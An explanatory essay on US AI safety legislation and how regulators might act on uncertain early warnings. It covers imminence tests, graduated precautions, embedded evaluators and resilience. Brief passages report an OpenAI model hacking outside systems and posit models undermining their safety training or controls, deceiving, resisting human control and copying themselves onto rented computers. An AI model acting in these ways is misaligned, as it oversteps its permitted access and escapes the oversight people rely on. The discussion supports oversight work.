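Federal proposals go much further, and several followed incidents. On 23 July 2026, after an OpenAI model had hacked outside systems, House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

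By December, three bills would each have created a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a model would stay off the market if the evidence was inconclusive. US law already treats pesticides this way. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1976 case about heptachlor and chlordane, the D.C. Circuit held that the company selling a pesticide bears the ultimate burden of showing that it is safe (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977).

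The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent organisations. SAFE would also let officials act on a leading indicator by limiting how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Its sponsors want emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

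Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but criticise the 18-month wait for most of its measures. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. During the wait, the government could act only under the emergency power, which requires evidence of immediate danger.

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters praised that version for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork". The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

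Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, is the most protective of developers. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

### Nineteen days in June

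The US government has already taken powerful models off the market without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, one of which, Claude Fable 5, had gone on general sale three days earlier. Customers got them back on 1 July. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticises the action as improvised, legally questionable and lacking due process.

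A government can have reasons to act quickly and without publishing its evidence. If a model helps people break into computer systems, it may do damage every week it stays on sale, and publishing the evidence could teach attackers how to use it for this. The measure was also easy to reverse, because Anthropic had not published the models' weights. If the danger was real, preventing it may have been worth 19 days of lost sales.

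The public could not check whether the alleged fault was real. The models' return doesn't settle this, since a government might restore a model because someone had fixed a fault or because there had never been one. If officials don't explain such decisions, nobody can work out how often they raise false alarms. A government could also use the same power against a company that had annoyed it, and the public could hardly tell the difference.

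Courts offer companies limited protection against export controls. The 2018 law behind most of the Commerce Department's export controls exempts them from the usual judicial review of agency decisions, although companies can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution. By comparison, when a federal court issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it.

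The rules for later models are also unclear. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, it was uncertain in July which models counted, how the review worked and whether it was truly voluntary. By mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, the administration had still not published the framework, so companies couldn't prepare for its threshold.

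Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this approach. The bill would make approval compulsory, but it could still give companies more protection from arbitrary decisions than they have now, because they could read the criteria in advance and challenge a refusal.

A government can let some people examine evidence that it keeps secret from the public. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit heard the case of a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. The judges held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. For classified evidence about an AI model, a judge could consult outside experts with security clearance. People who might disagree with the government would then still examine the evidence,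 which is the main purpose of requiring hard evidence.

### How soon is imminent?

The procedure in Anthropic's draft would have required the government to convince a judge before a withdrawal like the one in June. It would also protect companies and their customers from officials who exaggerate distant dangers. Judges are used to deciding whether harm is imminent, and a company can plan around a rule that will rarely apply.

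A danger can do great harm before it becomes imminent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in its first week, and that this weekly chance doubles every 13 weeks as more people learn to misuse it. A court will block the model once the chance of a disaster in the period ahead reaches 10 per cent, and the case takes six weeks. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the length of the period the court considers.

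| How far ahead the court looks | Standard met in week | Chance of a disaster by then | Chance of a disaster before the order takes effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 weeks | 59 | 35% | 45% |
| 13 weeks | 32 | 8% | 12% |
| 26 weeks | 12 | 2% | 3% |

All three rows use the same 10 per cent threshold and assume perfect evidence, so the delay comes only from what the court counts as imminent. Time in court matters more when the risk grows faster. If the chance of disaster doubled every four weeks, a court that looked four weeks ahead would find the standard met in week 17, with a 9 per cent chance that the disaster had already happened. Six weeks later, that chance would be 25 per cent.

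Looking further ahead weakens the evidence. A government could exaggerate a six-month forecast more easily than a one-month forecast, and a judge would find it harder to test. Requiring that a danger be imminent is therefore partly a way of requiring hard evidence.

American pesticide law offers a compromise. The EPA can suspend a pesticide as an "imminent hazard" while it carries out the slower process of banning it. In the heptachlor and chlordane case, the D.C. Circuit allowed suspension if serious harm was substantially likely during the year or two that the full process would take, even if no crisis was expected within days. Under the same test for AI, harm would be "imminent" if it was substantially likely before the government could complete a proper evaluation and hearing. If that took 26 weeks, the court in the example could act in week 12 instead of week 59.

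## How can rules use early signals without being misled by them?

Early signals leave time to act, but many are wrong, and people can exaggerate or hide them to get the decision they want. Officials can limit the harm from a wrong signal by starting with small precautions. They can also look for better signals, get proof sooner, or rely on protections that don't depend on a warning.

### Small precautions first

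A graduated response applies stronger precautions as the evidence gets stronger. In an invented example, a dangerous model would cause $100 million of damage, and its developer can choose one of three precautions. By the threshold C/(eL), monitoring is worth its cost if the probability of danger is above 1 per cent, stronger security if above 4 per cent, and a halt if above 40 per cent.

| Precaution | Cost | Damage averted | Better than doing nothing | Best of the three |
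|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitor how customers use the model | $0.05m | $5m | Above 1% | 1% to 5% |
| Strengthen security | $1m | $25m | Above 4% | 5% to 76% |
| Halt the release | $20m | $50m | Above 40% | Above 76% |

The last column compares the precautions with one another, which makes a halt much harder to justify. A halt averts $25 million more harm than stronger security but costs $19 million more, so it is the best choice only if the probability of danger is above 19/25, or 76 per cent. A regulator who has a milder option should therefore demand more evidence before ordering a halt than one who has none.

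Monitoring is worth more than the table shows, because it also produces evidence. Suppose the probability of danger is 3 per cent, too low to justify stronger security, and monitoring would raise an alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones, early enough for the developer to strengthen security. An alarm would then raise the probability of danger to about 20 per cent. Being able to respond to an alarm is worth about $360,000 on average, seven times the cost of monitoring.

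A halt is also easier to justify if it can end early. If tests in the first quarter of the halt could show whether the model is dangerous, the developer would always lose $5 million, but would lose the other $15 million only if the danger was real. The halt would then be better than doing nothing if the probability of danger was above 14 per cent, and better than stronger security if it was above 40 per cent.

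Anthropic used a middle step in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The main weakness of acting in steps is that it can be too slow. If officials need six weeks for each of three steps and the danger doubles every eight weeks, it will have grown almost fivefold by the time they complete the last step. They need permission to skip steps when the evidence is strong.

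Critics also fear that temporary measures will become permanent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions on AI could lead to a lasting expansion of government power, since each new technology with dangerous uses would seem to call for more. They want supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. Their own example is partly reassuring. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, but courts and later administrations rolled back the controls.

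An expiry date makes a restriction easier to reverse, because the people who want to keep it have to argue for it again. They may still win. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020, when Congress could not agree to renew them.

A restriction could also end when the reason for it no longer applies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a similar rule for the findings of safety audits, which can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. Each finding would list its assumptions and expire automatically once a key one no longer held. A regulator could similarly restrict a model until software makers had fixed the flaws it can exploit.

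Expiry dates suit precautions that officials can quickly reimpose, but they are risky when a lapse would allow something irreversible. If a ban on publishing a model's weights expires during a political deadlock, the developer can publish them the next day, and a new ban can't undo the release.

### Making warnings more reliable

A regulator who asks a room of experts how worried they are may mostly learn what the most senior person thinks. Structured elicitation reduces this problem. Each expert, working alone, first writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. The group then discusses the differences, everyone revises their estimate in private, and the organiser averages the results.

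Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, also suggest separating argument from scoring. One person would argue each case in words and another would turn the arguments into scores, so that two experts who agree do not get different scores because one is more cautious with numbers. Several experts would assess some of the same cases to show how far they agree. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that stating reasons first reduces the influence of people's prior beliefs but does not remove it.

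Regulators can also score forecasters on questions that will be settled by a set date, such as whether a model will complete a particular hacking exercise by June. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, point out that nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed.

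The review also recommends conditional questions, which ask forecasters for the probability of an attack with and without a precaution. Comparing the two answers gives an estimate of e, the share of the loss the precaution would avert. A regulator cannot get that estimate from a single forecast, such as a 20 per cent chance of an attack. However, the regulator will choose only one option, so nobody can ever score the forecast for the other.

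Several weak indicators can be strong evidence together, but only if they are wrong for different reasons. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If n equally reliable signals have normally distributed errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, together they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

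independent signals. With r at 0.5, ten signals are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two.

Suppose the probability of danger is 10 per cent before ten experts each raise an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 3. A regulator who treats the alarms as independent will multiply the odds by 3 ten times and put the probability above 99.9 per cent. If the alarms have a correlation of 0.5, the right answer is about 45 per cent. In the example above, this regulator would order a halt, while one who allowed for the correlation would ask for stronger security.

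Nobody can measure this correlation exactly for AI warnings, but a regulator can find out what evidence each one is based on. If ten employees base their warnings on the same test result, those warnings should count as little more than one. A staff survey, a test by an outside laboratory and a rise in reported attacks are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

Employees may also keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone reports a danger at 20 per cent of companies with a dangerous model and 2 per cent of the others. If legal protection triples both figures, the likelihood ratio of a report stays at 10, but three times as many dangers are reported. The absence of a report also becomes stronger evidence of safety. If one model in ten is dangerous, hearing nothing lowers the probability of danger to about 8 per cent without the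 protection and to under 5 per cent with it.

California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Some people want the law to reward whistleblowers too. Rewards could bring in more reports, but they also give people a reason to report dangers they do not believe in. If false reports rose faster than true ones, each report would be weaker evidence of danger.

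### Getting proof sooner

A regulator who wants hard evidence can require companies to produce it before anyone has shown that their models are dangerous. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws of this kind, none of which depends on a particular danger being real. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks themselves, pay for an independent assessment and report serious incidents. They would also document their computing power, security and procedures for shutting a system down.

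Casper and colleagues counted nine of the 15 goals as fully met by the European Union in February 2025 and one by the United States. State laws such as SB 53 have since met others. No jurisdiction met the goal of letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. They think such comparisons would change how companies behave. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers, since an opponent can use the document in court. If the law required the documents and a court could see that rivals had been more careful, a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.

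Developers may object that 15 duties are a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones, but this answer is weaker for smaller firms. Another objection is that the information will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only by persuading people that the laws are necessary.

Their proposals are close to those of people who want strong proof before restrictions. Rishi Bommasani's group first proposed four research milestones, including lists of the possible risks and policies, but Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague". The group has since asked for tests before release, more public disclosure and better records of harm. It also wants legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a model's safeguards to study misuse and may lose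 their accounts for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they complain that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains the incidents that journalists found interesting.

Even good tests come too late if outsiders run them only on a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do harm inside its developer before release. The risk also depends on the developer's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and testing the model alone cannot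 reveal that.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company to investigate early signals. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives a team from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. This is a change from June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing.

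OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

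The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

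The restriction matters because the company could steer assessors away from its most worried staff, even unintentionally. But Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least discount a reassuring report if the team could not examine the areas where danger was most likely.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to discuss checking companies' claims, because their claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove and no settled method exists for measuring that risk. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, scientists with no stake in the industry could help set standards, and everyone could judge the evaluators' work.

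Cotra works at METR, which does such investigations and would benefit from more of them. But she is asking METR to expose its own work to criticism, and a group that mainly wanted influence would have less reason to do that.

Brundage and colleagues put more weight on auditing. They argue that publishing information cannot create enough trust by itself, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They describe four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

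The right approach depends on whether experts know how to check the claim. An auditor can check today whether a company has restricted access to its model weights, because experts know roughly what good security looks like. Whether a model would resist human control is still a research question, so an audit would only confirm that the company had run a test whose meaning experts don't agree on.

Confidentiality limits both approaches. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report on the speed of the company's research, but the report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which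 METR says could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, and giving full reports to its board and sometimes to regulators. This gets evidence to decision-makers sooner, but it will not satisfy a rule that requires evidence outsiders can check. Such a rule would have to accept a trusted auditor's word instead.

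### Protection that needs no warning

Some precautions make sense before any sign of trouble appears. A building code requires fire exits in every building, and regulators can require banks to hold extra capital in calm years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites building codes and seat belts as rules that supported both innovation and public trust. An AI developer could similarly keep its models more secure than current threats require, so that an unexpected jump in ability would do less harm.

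Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. When computer worms spread across the early internet, people made software safer, fixed flaws faster and paid others to report them, rather than restricting access to computers. Similarly, governments could improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker had used AI. People can support such measures even if they disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

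They admit that the early years of internet security were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They also explain that governments have done so little because resilience requires many agencies and businesses to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Recommending resilience in place of restrictions leaves people with neither if the government never pays for the defences.

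A guide for policymakers published with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, takes a similar approach. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) summarise its advice as reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the capacity to adapt. They note that we may know AI can help with certain cyberattacks without being able to estimate how many more there will be. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records is better protected whether the increase is large or small.

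Mengesha and colleagues offer a method for choosing what to prepare. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The researchers therefore start from a wide range of scenarios, likely or not, and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and would that agency have the legal power to shut the computers down?

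In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities. The ability to bring institutions together quickly and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. A government could therefore start by naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, which costs little. The results are tentative because the researchers did the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice.

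The pilot also suggests that partial preparation may achieve little. Some scenarios in which people lose control of AI required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance of all 12 being ready would be only 28 per cent. The method doesn't establish when a government should start paying for the more expensive capabilities, so the government still needs some signal for those.

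Resilience works only if enough people and institutions survive to respond. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority*, argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Resilience would also fail if an AI system or a small group took power permanently, since nobody would be free to correct the mistake. Even a less extreme disaster can defeat it by damaging the power grid, hospitals and communications at once, because each normally helps the others recover.

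Some measures that help with ordinary harms could make these disasters more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition and open models, but acknowledge that both might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But an open release cannot be undone, so a government needs evidence about this danger beforehand.

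### Should crossing a threshold trigger action automatically?

Sarma and colleagues advise against using their indicators as automatic tripwires, which fix both the threshold and the response beforehand. They give three reasons: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

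That history is weak evidence against tripwires, because governments had not promised to act when a model passed a bar exam. It could equally show that, without a commitment, people can decide after each milestone that it was not the important one. People also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will hurt, which is part of the case for if-then commitments.

The review itself recommends "clear reassessment triggers". For example, planners who had assumed slow progress would have to revise their assumptions if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. So the disagreement is mainly about how much should happen automatically once a trigger is met. A trigger that only starts a reassessment leaves room for judgement, but it also allows officials to reassess and then do nothing.

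One compromise is to make the response automatic when a threshold is crossed, unless a named official overrides it and publishes the reasons. This shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to ignore the threshold. The official could still correct an obvious mistake, such as a high score from a faulty test. Full automation is best suited to responses that are easy to reverse and do little damage if they turn out to be wrong. It may also be necessary when a danger develops faster than officials can meet.

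Any fixed indicator gives people a reason to manipulate it. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking and released a different version. OpenAI paid for a mathematics test and had access to most of its problems, without the knowledge of the mathematicians who wrote them. These companies stood to gain from high scores, but a company that faced restrictions for a high score could stop testing as soon as a model came close to the limit.

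Regulators can make tests harder to game by keeping some secret, replacing them often and letting auditors choose which to use. But outsiders can't check a result from a secret test. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing a test's questions once they retire it.

Using more indicators makes a rule harder to game but causes more false alarms. Suppose a regulator watches ten independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm every quarter. At least one will go off falsely in 40 per cent of quarters, and in 87 per cent of years. People who keep responding to false alarms will eventually respond more slowly, or stop. If the regulator acts only when at least two indicators go off in the same quarter, false alarms fall to 9 per cent of quarters, but it will miss a danger that affects only one indicator.

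A warning that never ends also gives people little reason to pay attention. From 2002 to 2011, the US government rated the threat of terrorism on a five-colour scale, and the rating never fell below the middle colour. The system that replaced the scale issues alerts with an end date.

When a company takes a precaution, or a country requires one, rivals may not follow. Mengesha and colleagues argue that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor write that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, withholding a model may postpone the danger by only a few months.

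Those months can still be valuable if defenders use them. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, selected organisations could look for and repair flaws in their software. A repaired flaw stays repaired when a rival releases a similar model, so this part of the benefit did not depend on other companies' restraint. A pause that nobody uses to prepare is worthwhile only if rivals pause too, and each company needs a way to check that the others have paused.
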